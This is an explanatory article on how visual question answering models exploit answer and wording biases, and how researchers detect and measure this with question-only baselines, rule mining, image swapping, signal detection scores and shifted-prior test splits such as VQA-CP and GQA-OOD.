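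Hackstein and Bender tested this on Camelyon17, a set of medical images from several hospitals. They kept 100 images of the minority class, 90% of them with a misleading hospital cue, and added increasing numbers of majority images, 10% of which had the cue. Average accuracy across the groups was lowest with equal classes, rose with a moderate imbalance and fell again at 30 to 1. This shows a benefit of imbalance on natural images, but it does not confirm Chou and Hoang's mechanism, because the spurious ratio stayed at 90% throughout and each increase in imbalance also gave the network more data.

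The comparison by Goyal and colleagues is more relevant to VQA. In it, MCB did better on balanced yes/no questions after training on less skewed data. The parity shortcut may have been useful because it taught the network something it needed for the true rule, whereas a network that answers "yes" whenever a question begins "Is there a clock" learns nothing about what a clock looks like.

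## How can such a shortcut be detected?

Researchers can train a model without photographs to measure how many questions can be answered by guessing, and search for simple rules to find the patterns that make the guesses possible. Both methods describe the data, so to find out whether a particular model relies on these patterns, researchers change or remove the photograph and check whether the model's answer changes. The results are harder to interpret for yes/no questions than for others, because a model choosing between two answers is often right by luck.

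### Training a model without the photograph

Goyal and colleagues trained a question-only model on the training and validation sets of VQA 2.0 and compared its test scores with those of models that also received the photograph.

| Model | Yes/no | Number | Other | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 61.20% | 0.36% | 1.17% | 25.98% |
| Question only | 67.01% | 31.55% | 27.37% | 44.26% |
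| Similar design, with photograph | 73.46% | 35.18% | 41.83% | 54.22% |
| MCB | 78.82% | 38.28% | 53.36% | 62.27% |

On yes/no questions, the question-only model reaches 85% of MCB's accuracy. But it scores only about 6 points higher than always answering "yes", and MCB scores another 12 points higher.

The model in the third row has a similar design to the question-only model, so the gap between their scores is a cleaner measure of what the photograph contributes. That gap is 10 points overall and about 6 on yes/no questions. Comparing the question-only model with MCB is less clean because MCB also has a stronger image-recognition network and chooses among 3,000 answers instead of 1,000.

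The question-only score shows that wording and answers are correlated in both the training and the test data, but not that MCB uses this correlation. Suppose the question-only model gets 67 of 100 yes/no questions right and MCB gets 79. These scores would be the same whether MCB found all 79 answers in the photographs or guessed 67 from the wording and used the photographs only for the other 12.

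A low score from a model given only the question does not rule out shortcuts. A better language model might find patterns that a simple one misses, and some shortcuts depend on the image. A model that answers "tennis" whenever it detects a racket uses the image but fails when the question is about something else in the scene.

### Mining the training set for simple rules

In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched the training set of VQA 2.0 for patterns that combine words and objects. They first reduced each example to a list of ones and zeros that recorded which of about 13,000 words the question contained, which of 1,600 kinds of object an object detector found in the photograph, and which of 3,000 answers was correct. The list leaves out the order of the words and the positions of the objects, so any rule based on it must be superficial.

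An algorithm then found every set of words, objects and answers that occurred together in about eight or more training examples. Each set that included an answer became a rule, with the words and objects as its condition and the answer as its prediction. A rule's support is the number of examples that meet its condition, and its confidence is the share of those examples for which its prediction is correct.

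Dancette and colleagues discarded rules with a confidence below 30%. If several rules had the same condition, they kept only the one with the highest confidence. They also dropped a longer rule if a shorter one gave the same answer with higher confidence. For example, if "is" and "there" predict "yes" with 70% confidence, and adding "cat" lowers this to 60%, the longer rule is unnecessary.

About 1.12 million rules remained. About 90% of them combined words and objects, while some 50,000 used only words and 77,000 only objects. There are more rules than training examples because many rules overlap. For instance, one rule for questions about animals requires "what", "animals" and a giraffe, and another also requires "these".

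One of the rules predicts "tennis" if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph shows a racket. It is right for 98% of the 667 matching training examples and 99% of the 291 matching validation examples. One exception is the question "What sport field is in the background?", to which the answer is "soccer". A rule based only on words predicts "white" for questions containing "what", "color", "is" and "snow". It fails when the question is about the color of a pink snow suit.

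The researchers tested such rules by letting them vote on each validation question, giving more weight to more confident rules. The vote scored 42.26%, close to the 44.12% of a network that sees only the question. This shows that the rules hold beyond the training set, but a network may have learned other patterns or none of these rules.

### Testing models where the rules fail

Dancette and colleagues next collected the 63,298 validation questions for which every matching rule gives the wrong answer. They call these questions counterexamples and the resulting test VQA-CE. The "easy" subset contains the 147,681 questions for which at least one matching rule is right. The remaining 3,375 questions match no rule. VQA-CE works on models trained on the ordinary dataset, unlike tests that change the answer frequencies between training and testing.

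| Model | All validation questions | Counterexamples | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined rules | 42.26% | 0.00% | 61.13% |
| Question only | 44.12% | 11.59% | 58.61% |
| UpDn | 63.52% | 33.91% | 76.69% |
| BLOCK | 63.89% | 32.91% | 77.65% |
| ViLBERT | 67.77% | 39.24% | 80.50% |

All three models that receive the photograph score about 30 points lower on the counterexamples than overall. BLOCK, which combines question and image in a more elaborate way than UpDn, scores slightly higher overall but a point lower on the counterexamples. Its advantage therefore comes from questions that simple rules can answer. ViLBERT, which its developers first trained on a large collection of captioned images, does better on both subsets.

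According to the supplement to *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, most yes/no questions are in the easy subset, while "number" and "other" questions are more evenly divided between the easy and counterexample subsets. Questions that begin with "is", "are", "does" or "do" are mostly easy, and those that begin with "what", "where" or "why" are mostly counterexamples.

A question is "easy" in VQA-CE if at least one of the rules it matches predicts the right answer, and most questions match several rules. If one matching rule predicts "yes" and another "no", a yes/no question is easy whatever its answer. So being in the easy subset is weak evidence that someone could guess the answer, and VQA-CE is a poor test of whether a model chooses between "yes" and "no" from the wording.

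The different mix of questions also explains part of the drop in accuracy. Jolly and colleagues' joint network, a version of UpDn, scored 51.4% on non-polar questions. If the counterexamples contained no yes/no questions, we would expect UpDn to lose about 12 of the 30 points for that reason alone. The other 18 could come from reliance on the rules, but also from rarer answers and harder questions.

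Mistakes by the object detector are a smaller problem. In one case, the detector labelled a scooter as a skateboard, so the question matched a rule that should not have applied. With human-made object labels, UpDn scored 37.77% on the counterexamples, 4 points more than with the detector's labels but still far below its overall score.

More specific evidence comes from comparing a rule's predictions with a model's. One rule predicts "skateboarding" when the question contains the words "what", "this" and "sport" and the photograph shows a skateboard. It applied to 31 validation questions, and UpDn and ViLBERT gave this answer to all of them, including four for which it was wrong. The question-only network never answered "skateboarding" and mostly chose "baseball". However, four exceptions are very few, and Dancette and colleagues listed only the rules that agreed most closely with the models,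 out of more than a million. A model could also answer "skateboarding" because it mistook a scooter for a skateboard, which would be a recognition error and not a shortcut.

### Changing the photograph

A more direct test is to keep the question and change the photograph. In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (2016), Agrawal, Batra and Parikh found 263 questions in the validation set of VQA 1.0 that were each asked about at least 25 photographs. For 56% of these questions, a simple network gave the same answer for at least half of the photographs. MCB did so for 40%.

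However, a repeated answer is often correct. On questions where MCB gave the same answer for 50% to 55% of the photographs, its accuracy averaged 73%, compared with 60% on the whole validation set. Workers asked "What covers the ground?" only when they saw snow, so a model that recognized the ground cover in every photograph would also answer "snow" every time.

The complementary pairs in VQA 2.0 avoid this problem, because both photographs have the same correct answer in only about 9% of pairs. When a model gives identical answers to a pair, at least one is therefore usually wrong. Goyal and colleagues found that HieCoAtt, trained on VQA 1.0, gave identical answers in 59.9% of pairs and answered both photographs correctly in only 13.5%. Training on balanced data changed these figures to 49.4% and 17.7%. But a model can also give identical answers because it fails to detect the difference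 between the photographs, which are similar by design.

Replacing the photograph with a random one makes the difference much larger. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, did this without retraining the model. Their score for the image is

P = (accuracy with the right photograph) − (average accuracy with random photographs).

The random photographs came from other questions in the same test set, so the model still received ordinary images. The accuracy of LXMERT, a transformer trained on many pairs of images and text, dropped from 60.86% to 16.81% on questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers. On yes/no questions, it dropped only from 85.30% to 64.58%.

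The figures do not support the conclusion by Gat and colleagues that models mostly ignore the photograph on yes/no questions. With only two possible answers, even a model that bases its answer entirely on the wrong photograph will be right about half the time, so its accuracy cannot drop as much as on other questions. A better comparison is with the score for always giving the same answer, which is 49.49% according to Gat and colleagues and 61.20% in the test results of Goyal and colleagues. LXMERT scores between 24 and 36 points higher than this, and it loses 21 of those points when the photographs are random. By either figure, more than half of its lead depends on having the right photograph.

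The result is much clearer for CSS, a training method that masks important objects or words and assigns new answers to the altered examples. On yes/no questions in the redivided version of VQA 2.0, a model trained this way scored 83.11% with the right photographs and 82.52% with random ones. Its accuracy was the highest of the three methods compared, but accuracy alone did not show that the model could do almost as well without the right photographs. It answered "yes" to almost every question that began with "has", for example, and "yes" was usually correct for those questions in this test.

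Random replacement also has limits. *SHAPE* (2022) points out that it creates combinations of image and question that do not follow the original distribution. Some replacements come from examples with the same correct answer and others from examples with a different one, and their opposite effects can cancel out in the average. For instance, if the original photograph and its replacement both show a dog, a model that uses the image should answer "yes" to "Is there a dog?" both times.

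Removing words from the question can also reveal a shortcut. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh cut questions short and compared the answers with those to the full questions. For 45% of the questions, the model MCB gave the same answer after reading only half of the words. The researchers also removed one part of speech at a time, and the answers changed most often when they left out question words such as "what".

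### Removing or covering the photograph

Removing the photograph shows what a trained model can answer without it, but not how the model answers when the photograph is there. A model might guess "yes" without an image but use the image to reach the same answer when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of how models can appear to use an image, compares responses with and without the image. It treats the result only as a proxy for reliance on text, because that reliance is not visible in the output when an image is present.

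The choice of replacement image also matters. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes models retrained to refuse when the image does not contain the necessary evidence. They no longer answered when given a blank image, but sometimes still answered when given a wrong image of the same general kind. Someone who tested them only with blank images would have missed this.

A more specific test is to cover only the part of the image that the question is about. If a model answers "yes" to "Is there a clock?" and still answers "yes" after someone covers the only clock with a grey patch, its answer evidently didn't depend on the clock, although it may have depended on something else in the photograph, such as the tower around it. If the answer changes to "no", the cause could be the missing clock or the patch itself. Covering an equally large area elsewhere in the photograph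 helps to distinguish between the two.

### Why attention maps are weak evidence

Many VQA models compute attention weights, which determine how much each part of the photograph contributes to the image features. Researchers can display these weights as a map, and other methods produce similar maps by estimating which pixels affected the answer. If a question is about a clock, a map that highlights the clock does not prove that the model found the answer there.

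Attention weights typically add up to 1, however much the image features affect the answer. A model can therefore concentrate its attention on the clock and still answer "yes" because of the wording of the question. An attention map also shows which parts of the image the model weighted most, but not how it used them. A model that follows the rule "what + sport + racket" would highlight the racket, just like one that correctly recognises a tennis match. Dancette and colleagues add that someone has to interpret such maps, or collect extra annotations, to decide whether they reveal a shortcut.

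Newer models can explain their answers in words, but these explanations have the same weakness. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked late-2025 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. The researchers found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and ones based on real images, so a detailed description does not prove that a model used the image.

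### Finding guessable questions in current benchmarks

Current vision-language models accept text without an image, so researchers can test them on the questions alone instead of training a separate question-only model. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models this way on six benchmarks, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average.

These percentages include answers that are correct by chance. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images with options A to E, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score about 20%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the share kept to 57%. The problem is greater for yes/no questions, where random guessing would score about 50%. If a model scores 80% with images, that is 62.5% of its accuracy.

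Luck also increases with the number of models. DatologyAI (2026), in *DatBench*, gives the probability that at least one of M random guessers picks the right answer from N options:

1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴹ.

*DatBench* reports that, without the image, models can correctly answer more than 70% of the VQA 2.0 samples it tested. The question-only model in 2017 scored far lower, at 44%, but the two figures are comparable only if the same rule was used to count a question as answered. If one correct answer from any of several models is enough, nearly all yes/no questions will qualify by luck. When three models guess at random, the chance that at least one is right is 87.5% with two options and 58% with four.

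Asadi and colleagues used such a criterion to clean benchmarks, removing every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left only 23% of MicroVQA, though the filter would have removed about 49% of the questions even if all three models had guessed at random. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images, which is below chance. The filter may have kept questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, so the low score does not directly measure how well the model interprets images.

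Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, estimated the role of chance. They tested three models on MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 four-option questions whose developers had removed questions that language models could answer without the image. The models' average accuracy was the same with and without the image on 20.2% of the questions. The researchers then shuffled the no-image results among the questions 999 times. On average, 17.0% of the questions still had equal accuracy, so chance would account for all but about 3 percentage points of the 20.2%.

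Equal accuracy with and without the image also doesn't mean that a question can be guessed. All three models were wrong both with and without the image on 164 of the 303 questions concerned. All three answered correctly without it on only 26 questions, and we would expect about 23 if they had guessed independently at random. The excess over chance was largest in mathematics and science, where general knowledge can more easily replace the image.

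Some models decline to answer without an image, which complicates the comparison. GPT-5-nano, one of the three models, gave no recognisable option for 67.5% of the questions without images, compared with 10.3% with them. The score depends on how the grading program handles these replies. According to *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026), some benchmarks choose an option at random and others assign a default answer. A model can therefore receive points for a question it didn't answer.

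The instructions also affect the result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it was less accurate on most question categories than when they left the image out without telling it. A test that asks models to guess may therefore miss questions that they can answer without the image. The researchers suggest that the model uses different information in the two cases, but they did not examine how it works internally.

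Degtiarev and colleagues also tried their method on HallusionBench, a set of 951 yes/no questions. Its designers had marked which questions require the image. Ranking the questions by how much the image improved accuracy separated these from the rest no better than chance. With only three models and two possible answers, too many results on individual questions depend on luck.

A model can answer correctly without the image by using general knowledge or a pattern in the benchmark. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separate the two by training a text-only language model on part of the benchmark itself. They divide the questions into five parts, train the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested it on all five. The model's improvement from this training shows how much it can learn from patterns in the questions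 and answers.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7% | 42.7% |
| CV-Bench | 47.3% | 60.3% |
| MMStar | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| MMMU | 34.2% | 33.6% |

Many of the questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench come from templates. More than half of the answers to counting questions in VSI-Bench are "2", a skew like that in VQA's "how many" questions. In CV-Bench, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them. MMMU consists of college-level questions, and the language model learned almost nothing from patterns in them. GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, which suggests that it relied mainly on general knowledge.

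Skewed answers can also make a model look better at vision than it is. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that answers questions about videos, on 10,000 questions generated the same way as those in VSI-Bench. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and 18.8 without them. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without the videos, and testing the model only with them would not have shown this.

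## How is reliance on the frequent answer measured?

Overall accuracy depends on how well a model tells "yes" from "no" and on how readily it gives the more common answer. To separate these, researchers measure accuracy separately for each answer, ask the same question about different photographs, or test on data in which an answer that was frequent in training is rare. A model can do well on some of these measures without using the photograph.

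### A worked example

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions, 800 with the answer "yes" and 200 with the answer "no". A model that always answers "yes" scores 80%. Another model is right on 90% of the "yes" questions and 60% of the "no" questions. It gets 720 + 120 = 840 right and scores 84%, only 4 points more.

Per-class accuracy is the share of questions with a given correct answer that a model gets right, here 90% for "yes" and 60% for "no". Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 75%. Always answering "yes" gives per-class accuracies of 100% and 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

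If the frequencies are reversed, so that 200 questions have the answer "yes" and 800 have "no", the accuracy of the constant answer drops to 20% and that of the other model to 66%, although neither has changed. The drop equals the change in the share of "yes" questions (0.6) times the gap between accuracy on "yes" questions and accuracy on "no" questions. That gap is 100 points for the constant answer and 30 for the other model, so they lose 60 and 18 points.

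Counting how often a model answers "yes" can miss the bias. On the original test, the 84% model gives 720 correct and 80 incorrect "yes" answers. The total of 800 matches the number of questions whose correct answer is "yes", because the 80 wrong "yes" answers offset 80 wrong "no" answers. On the reversed test, the same model answers "yes" 500 times, although "yes" is correct for only 200 questions.

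### Separating sensitivity from a lean towards "yes"

Signal detection theory separates a model's ability to discriminate from its preference for one answer. Researchers in psychophysics developed it to describe perceptual decisions under uncertainty, as *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recounts. In the version that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) presents, an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. For a yes/no question, the hit rate H is the share of "yes" questions that the model answers "yes", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of "no" questions that it answers "yes". Sensitivity d′ and criterion c are then

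d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Sensitivity is the distance between the evidence for "yes" questions and for "no" questions, in units of their spread. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A negative c means that the model leans towards "yes".

In the worked example, H is 0.9 and F is 0.4, so z(H) is 1.28 and z(F) is −0.25. This gives a d′ of about 1.53 and a c of about −0.51. Reversing the frequencies changes neither value. The table compares this model with two others that have the same d′ but different values of c.

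| Model | Right on "yes" | Right on "no" | 800 "yes", 200 "no" | 200 "yes", 800 "no" | Balanced accuracy | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 100% | 0% | 80% | 20% | 50% | undefined |
| Worked example | 90% | 60% | 84% | 66% | 75% | −0.51 |
| Same sensitivity, no lean | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78% | 0 |
| Same sensitivity, best lean for 80% "yes" | 95% | 45% | 85% | 55% | 70% | −0.90 |

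The model without a lean scores lower on the original test than the constant answer, although it is the only one of the four whose score does not depend on the answer frequencies. The last row uses the criterion that maximises accuracy under this theory,

c = ln[P(no)/P(yes)] / d′,

which is ln(0.25)/1.53, or −0.90. The model in the worked example therefore leans towards "yes" less than an ideal observer would if "yes" were right 80% of the time. A negative c is evidence of a preference, but whether that preference is a mistake depends on how common "yes" will be in use.

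*Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) gives an example from a yes/no task about videos. Qwen2.5-72B scored 60% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%, and both had a d′ of 0.51. But Qwen's c was +0.08, close to neutral, while Gemini's was −0.70.

For a constant answer, H and F are both 0 or both 1, where z is infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) avoids this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before computing the rates. A constant answer then has a d′ of 0 if there are equally many "yes" and "no" questions, but with 800 "yes" and 200 "no" questions it has a d′ of 0.42, only because of the correction. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if all models have hit rates near 100%, any difference in d′ or c comes from the false-alarm rate alone, so the two measures cannot separate better discrimination from greater caution.

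The theory also assumes that changing only a model's preference changes c but not d′. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that this held approximately for language models judging texts. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected both c and d′ in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*.

### Why the wording must stay the same

Balanced accuracy and d′ correct for an overall surplus of "yes", but not for a skew in the answers to a given question, P(A|Q). In the earlier example, nearly all of the 100 questions about clocks are answered "yes", and most of the 253 about standing men are answered "no". A model that ignores the photographs and always answers "yes" about clocks and "no" about men gets 98 of the 176 "yes" questions and 175 of the 177 "no" questions right.

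A model that answers from the question's wording alone has a balanced accuracy of 77% and a d′ of 2.4, higher than that of the model in the worked example. The formulas do not separate evidence in the wording from evidence in the image, so a model can score well by reading only the question. Within the clock questions, this model always gives the same answer, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, and the same is true within the questions about men. To measure reliance on the language prior, researchers therefore have to compute these scores separately for each question or question type and then average them.

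### Averages over question types and answers

Overall accuracy can be high even when a model does poorly on rare question types, especially in datasets with thousands of answers. *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* (Kafle and Kanan, 2017) points out that in VQA 1.0, a 15% improvement on questions beginning with "Is" or "Are" would raise overall accuracy by more than 5%, while answering every "Why" and "Where" question correctly would raise it by only 4.1%.

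They built a dataset called TDIUC, with about 1.65 million questions in 12 types, and proposed to compute accuracy for each type before averaging. The arithmetic mean per type gives every type the same weight. The harmonic mean per type is

T / (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … + 1/a_T),

where T is the number of types and each a is the accuracy on one type. It falls sharply if any type has a low accuracy. For two types with accuracies of 90% and 30%, the arithmetic mean is 60% and the harmonic mean 45%.

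Neither average corrects for skewed answers within a question type. To do this, Kafle and Kanan compute a normalised accuracy, which averages the accuracies for each distinct answer within a type. In TDIUC, "two" is the answer to more than 35% of the counting questions, which have 16 distinct answers. Always answering "two" therefore gives a plain accuracy above 35% but a normalised accuracy of one sixteenth, or about 6%. For questions about whether an object is present, which have only two answers, normalised accuracy is the same as balanced accuracy.

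*A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) notes that a large gap between a model's plain and normalised scores suggests that it does badly on rarer answers. Too few training examples could also explain this poor performance.

Equal weights also make the scores noisier. TDIUC has 657,134 questions about object presence and 521 about what objects can be used for. The test set contains 30% of the data, so about 156 of those 521 questions determine a twelfth of the arithmetic mean. In the normalised version, one mistake on an answer that occurs only once in the test set lowers the score as much as missing every question with a common answer.

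### The language-prior score

In *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2019) proposed measuring reliance on frequent answers with a single number. They had found that many of the wrong answers models gave to "how many" questions were "2", "1" or "3", which are also the most frequent correct answers in training.

Their language-prior score gives each answer i within question type j the value

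LP = (1 − P) × σ(s).

P is the answer's precision, which is how often the answer is correct when the model gives it. The variable s is the share of training questions of that type that have the answer, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The final score is averaged over the answers in each type, and then over all types. Guo and colleagues intend a high score to mean that the model often gives frequent answers when they are wrong.

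On "how many" questions in VQA 2.0, a question-only model scored 49.80%, compared with 48.01% for UpDn and 46.30% for Counter, a model with a module for counting. On "what animal" questions, whose answers are more evenly distributed, the question-only model scored 53.55%, compared with 33.81% for UpDn and 31.09% for Counter. Guo and colleagues take the question-only model's higher scores, and its small lead on the more skewed question type, as evidence that the measure works.

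However, the formula hardly depends on how common an answer is. The share s lies between 0 and 1, so σ(s) lies between 0.50 and 0.73. The answer "2" makes up 27% of the "how many" answers in the VQA 2.0 training set, so its σ(s) is 0.57 and it counts only about 13% more than an answer that almost never occurs. The score therefore mostly measures how often a model's answers are wrong.

The worked example shows how the language-prior score can be misleading. If 80% of the training answers are also "yes", the model that is right on 90% of "yes" questions and 60% of "no" questions scores 14%. A model that is right on 60% of "yes" questions and 90% of "no" questions scores 19%, which would mean that it relies more on the language prior, although it prefers the rare answer. A model that picks at random among many answers also scores near 50%, because almost all its answers are wrong.

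The definition also does not cover answers that the model never gives, for which precision is zero divided by zero. If the average includes every training answer, the score for a type with more than seven answers cannot reach the 53.55% that Guo and colleagues report for animals, so they may have averaged only over answers that the model gave at least once. Across all of VQA 2.0, UpDn and Counter score nearly the same, at 29.71% and 29.74%.

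### Consistency across complementary pairs

Pair consistency is the share of complementary pairs in VQA 2.0 for which a model answers the question correctly for both photographs. Goyal and colleagues found that HieCoAtt's pair consistency was 13.5% after training on unbalanced data and 17.7% after training on balanced data.

HieCoAtt's overall accuracy on the same validation data was 50.31% and 54.57%. If its mistakes on the two photographs in a pair were independent, it would get both right in about 25% and 30% of pairs. These estimates are rough because VQA accuracy gives partial credit and some questions have no partner. But the observed figures are little more than half as high, so HieCoAtt often gets one photograph right and the other wrong, as we would expect from a model that relies on the question's wording or cannot tell the similar photographs apart.

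On yes/no questions, chance affects pair consistency less than accuracy. On pairs with one "yes" and one "no", a model that always gives the same answer to the same question gets 0% of pairs right, and a coin toss gets 25%. The model in the worked example would get 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, if its mistakes were independent. This figure does not change with the overall frequency of "yes", whereas the model's accuracy is 84% or 66% depending on the test. Goyal and colleagues report pair consistency only for all questions together, so their figures cannot be compared directly with the 25% for a coin toss.

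### Reversing the frequencies in VQA-CP

Another approach is to make the answer frequencies differ between training and testing. VQA-CP ("changing priors") does this for each question type. Agrawal and colleagues made it by redividing the public training and validation questions of VQA 2.0, without changing any question, photograph or answer.

Questions were first grouped by question type and correct answer. For example, "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong together if both answers are "white". An algorithm then went through the groups and placed each one in the test set, unless it was already in the training set. After each step, it found the remaining group with the most words that appeared in the test set but not yet in the training set, and added that group to the training set. Once the test set held about a third of the data, the remaining groups went into the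 training set.

The algorithm assigns whole groups of questions to either the training set or the test set, so the most common answer to "what sport" questions can be "tennis" in training and "baseball" in the test. The split has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. The training set contains 99% of the content words in the test questions, so unfamiliar vocabulary is not the main difficulty.

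The table gives accuracy on yes/no questions. Agrawal and colleagues trained each model separately for the two columns.

| Model | VQA 2.0 validation | VQA-CP test |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer per question type | 64.42% | 19.36% |
| Question only | 67.95% | 35.09% |
| Similar design, with photograph | 73.06% | 34.25% |
| Stacked Attention Networks (SAN) | 68.89% | 38.35% |
| MCB | 77.91% | 41.01% |

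The most common training answer should be wrong on every test question, but it still scores 19% because VQA accuracy gives credit for answers that only a minority of annotators gave.

All the models score below 50% on the test, which is worse than random guessing. Harder photographs alone could lower accuracy towards chance but not below it, so the models must be using a cue that leads to the wrong answer. The question-only model can only have got that cue from the wording. Adding the photograph to a similar design raises accuracy by about 5 points on VQA 2.0 but does not improve it on the test.

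MCB may still get useful information from the photograph despite this result. In the worked example, accuracy dropped from 84% to 66% although sensitivity stayed the same. A strong enough bias toward the frequent answer can push accuracy below 50% even in a model that uses the image. VQA-CP results are therefore good evidence that a model depends on the training frequencies, but a poor measure of how much information it gets from the photograph.

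### How answering against the prior can pass for understanding

Researchers soon used VQA-CP to compare methods for reducing the language prior. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found three faults in these comparisons.

Most methods exploited the way Agrawal and colleagues had built the test, in which the answer frequencies for each question type are roughly the inverse of those in training. If "no" is common in training for questions with certain opening words, "yes" will be common in the test. A model can therefore do well by giving whichever answer was rare in training, which requires no more use of the photograph than giving the common one. Some methods exploit this reversal deliberately, while others do so accidentally because they penalise the model for agreeing with the training frequencies.

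VQA-CP also has no official validation set, so most researchers used the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. This lets the answer frequencies in the test set influence the model, although the test is meant to imitate a situation where they are unknown.

Finally, most researchers checked performance on ordinary data only after retraining the model on VQA 2.0, so they were evaluating two models with different weights. In VQA 2.0, "yes" and "no" are nearly balanced for many question types, so a method that reverses the training frequencies has little to reverse. The method may appear harmless there even if the model trained on VQA-CP does badly on questions like those in its training data.

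To demonstrate these problems, Teney and colleagues built several methods that they describe as having no practical use. One picks an answer at random, in proportion to how often each answer occurred in training for questions with the same opening words. Another inverts those frequencies, without using the photograph or the rest of the question. If "no" had occurred 800 times and "yes" 200 times, it would weight "yes" by 1/200 and "no" by 1/800, and so answer "yes" 80% of the time.

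Two other methods start from UpDn. One gives UpDn's second most probable answer. The other trains UpDn on copies of the questions paired with randomly chosen photographs, and penalises it when it assigns a high probability to the correct answer for these copies. The table shows accuracy on yes/no questions. In the middle columns, both test results come from the same model.

| Method | Trained on VQA-CP: held-out training questions | Trained on VQA-CP: test | Retrained and tested on VQA 2.0 |
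|---|---|---|---|
| Random, training frequencies | 70.10% | 25.87% | 65.55% |
| Random, inverted frequencies | 55.36% | 83.25% | 64.11% |
| UpDn | 79.45% | 42.98% | 77.66% |
| UpDn, top answer discarded | 44.12% | 82.44% | 48.22% |
| UpDn, strong random-photograph penalty | 64.22% | 83.89% | 76.53% |

Inverted guessing scored 83.25% on the test, about 10 points more than the best published method in the comparison. Replacing UpDn's top answer with its second most probable one nearly doubled its score, although this added no information about the photograph. On a yes/no question, the replacement usually changes "yes" to "no" or the reverse, which raises the score whenever the original answers were wrong more often than right.

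The scores of inverted guessing also show that the split is less strict than described. The method can only give answers that occurred in training for the same opening words, so if a question type had only "no" in training and only "yes" in the test, it would always answer "no" and fail. Its high score implies that both answers usually occur in training, but in very different proportions.

Retraining can hide a loss of accuracy, as it does with the random-photograph penalty. In the VQA 2.0 column, the penalty appears to lower accuracy on ordinary yes/no questions by only about 1 point. But the model that scored 83.89% on the VQA-CP test is 15 points less accurate than plain UpDn on held-out questions from VQA-CP's training set.

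The models that Agrawal and colleagues tested had not been designed for VQA-CP, so their low scores still show reliance on training frequencies. UpDn provides even better evidence, because the same trained model scored 79.45% on held-out questions and 42.98% on the test.

Teney and colleagues recommend setting aside 8,000 random questions from the VQA-CP training set and testing the same model, with the same settings, on both these questions and the test set. They also recommend analysing only questions with answers other than "yes", "no" or a number. Blind guessing rarely works on these questions because they have so many possible answers. Inverted guessing, for example, scored 0.02%. Researchers should tune simple baselines as carefully as their own method, average small improvements over several runs, and check that a stronger penalty produces a stronger effect.

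For future datasets, they suggest running several tests with different kinds and degrees of change, reporting several scores instead of one, and including pairs of examples that differ only in what determines the answer. Leaving out yes/no questions makes VQA-CP harder to exploit, but it also leaves reliance on "yes" and "no" unmeasured. The paired examples are more useful for measuring that reliance, because a model that follows the prior and a model that reverses it each give the same answer to both members of a pair.

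### Testing rare answers without retraining

A test can also keep the training data unchanged and score frequent and rare answers separately. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues introduced such a test, GQA-OOD, in *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should VQA Expect Them To?* GQA-OOD is based on GQA, a dataset of questions that a program generated from detailed descriptions of photographs. The questions fall into narrow groups, such as those about the color of a particular kind of flower.

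For each group, Kervadec and colleagues computed the entropy of the answers and divided it by the logarithm of the number of possible answers. The result is 1 if all answers are equally common. They kept groups with a value below 0.9, which for a group with two possible answers means that one of them is right more than about 68% of the time. Within each group, an answer belongs to the tail if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer, and to the head otherwise.

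In the worked example, the average answer occurs 500 times, so the limit is 600. "No" is in the tail and "yes" is in the head, so the model's tail accuracy is its accuracy on "no" (60%) and its head accuracy is its accuracy on "yes" (90%).

On GQA-OOD's test set, a question-only model scored 34.8% on the head and 24.0% on the tail. UpDn scored 49.1% and 42.1%, and LXMERT scored 57.7% and 49.8%. The relative drop from head to tail was much larger for the question-only model.

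Kervadec and colleagues checked that tail accuracy responds to skew in the training data by training UpDn on two equal-sized versions of GQA, one with smoothed answer frequencies and one without. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 60.7% with smoothing and 59.8% without. Accuracy on the rarest answers was 24.6% with smoothing and 18.3% without.

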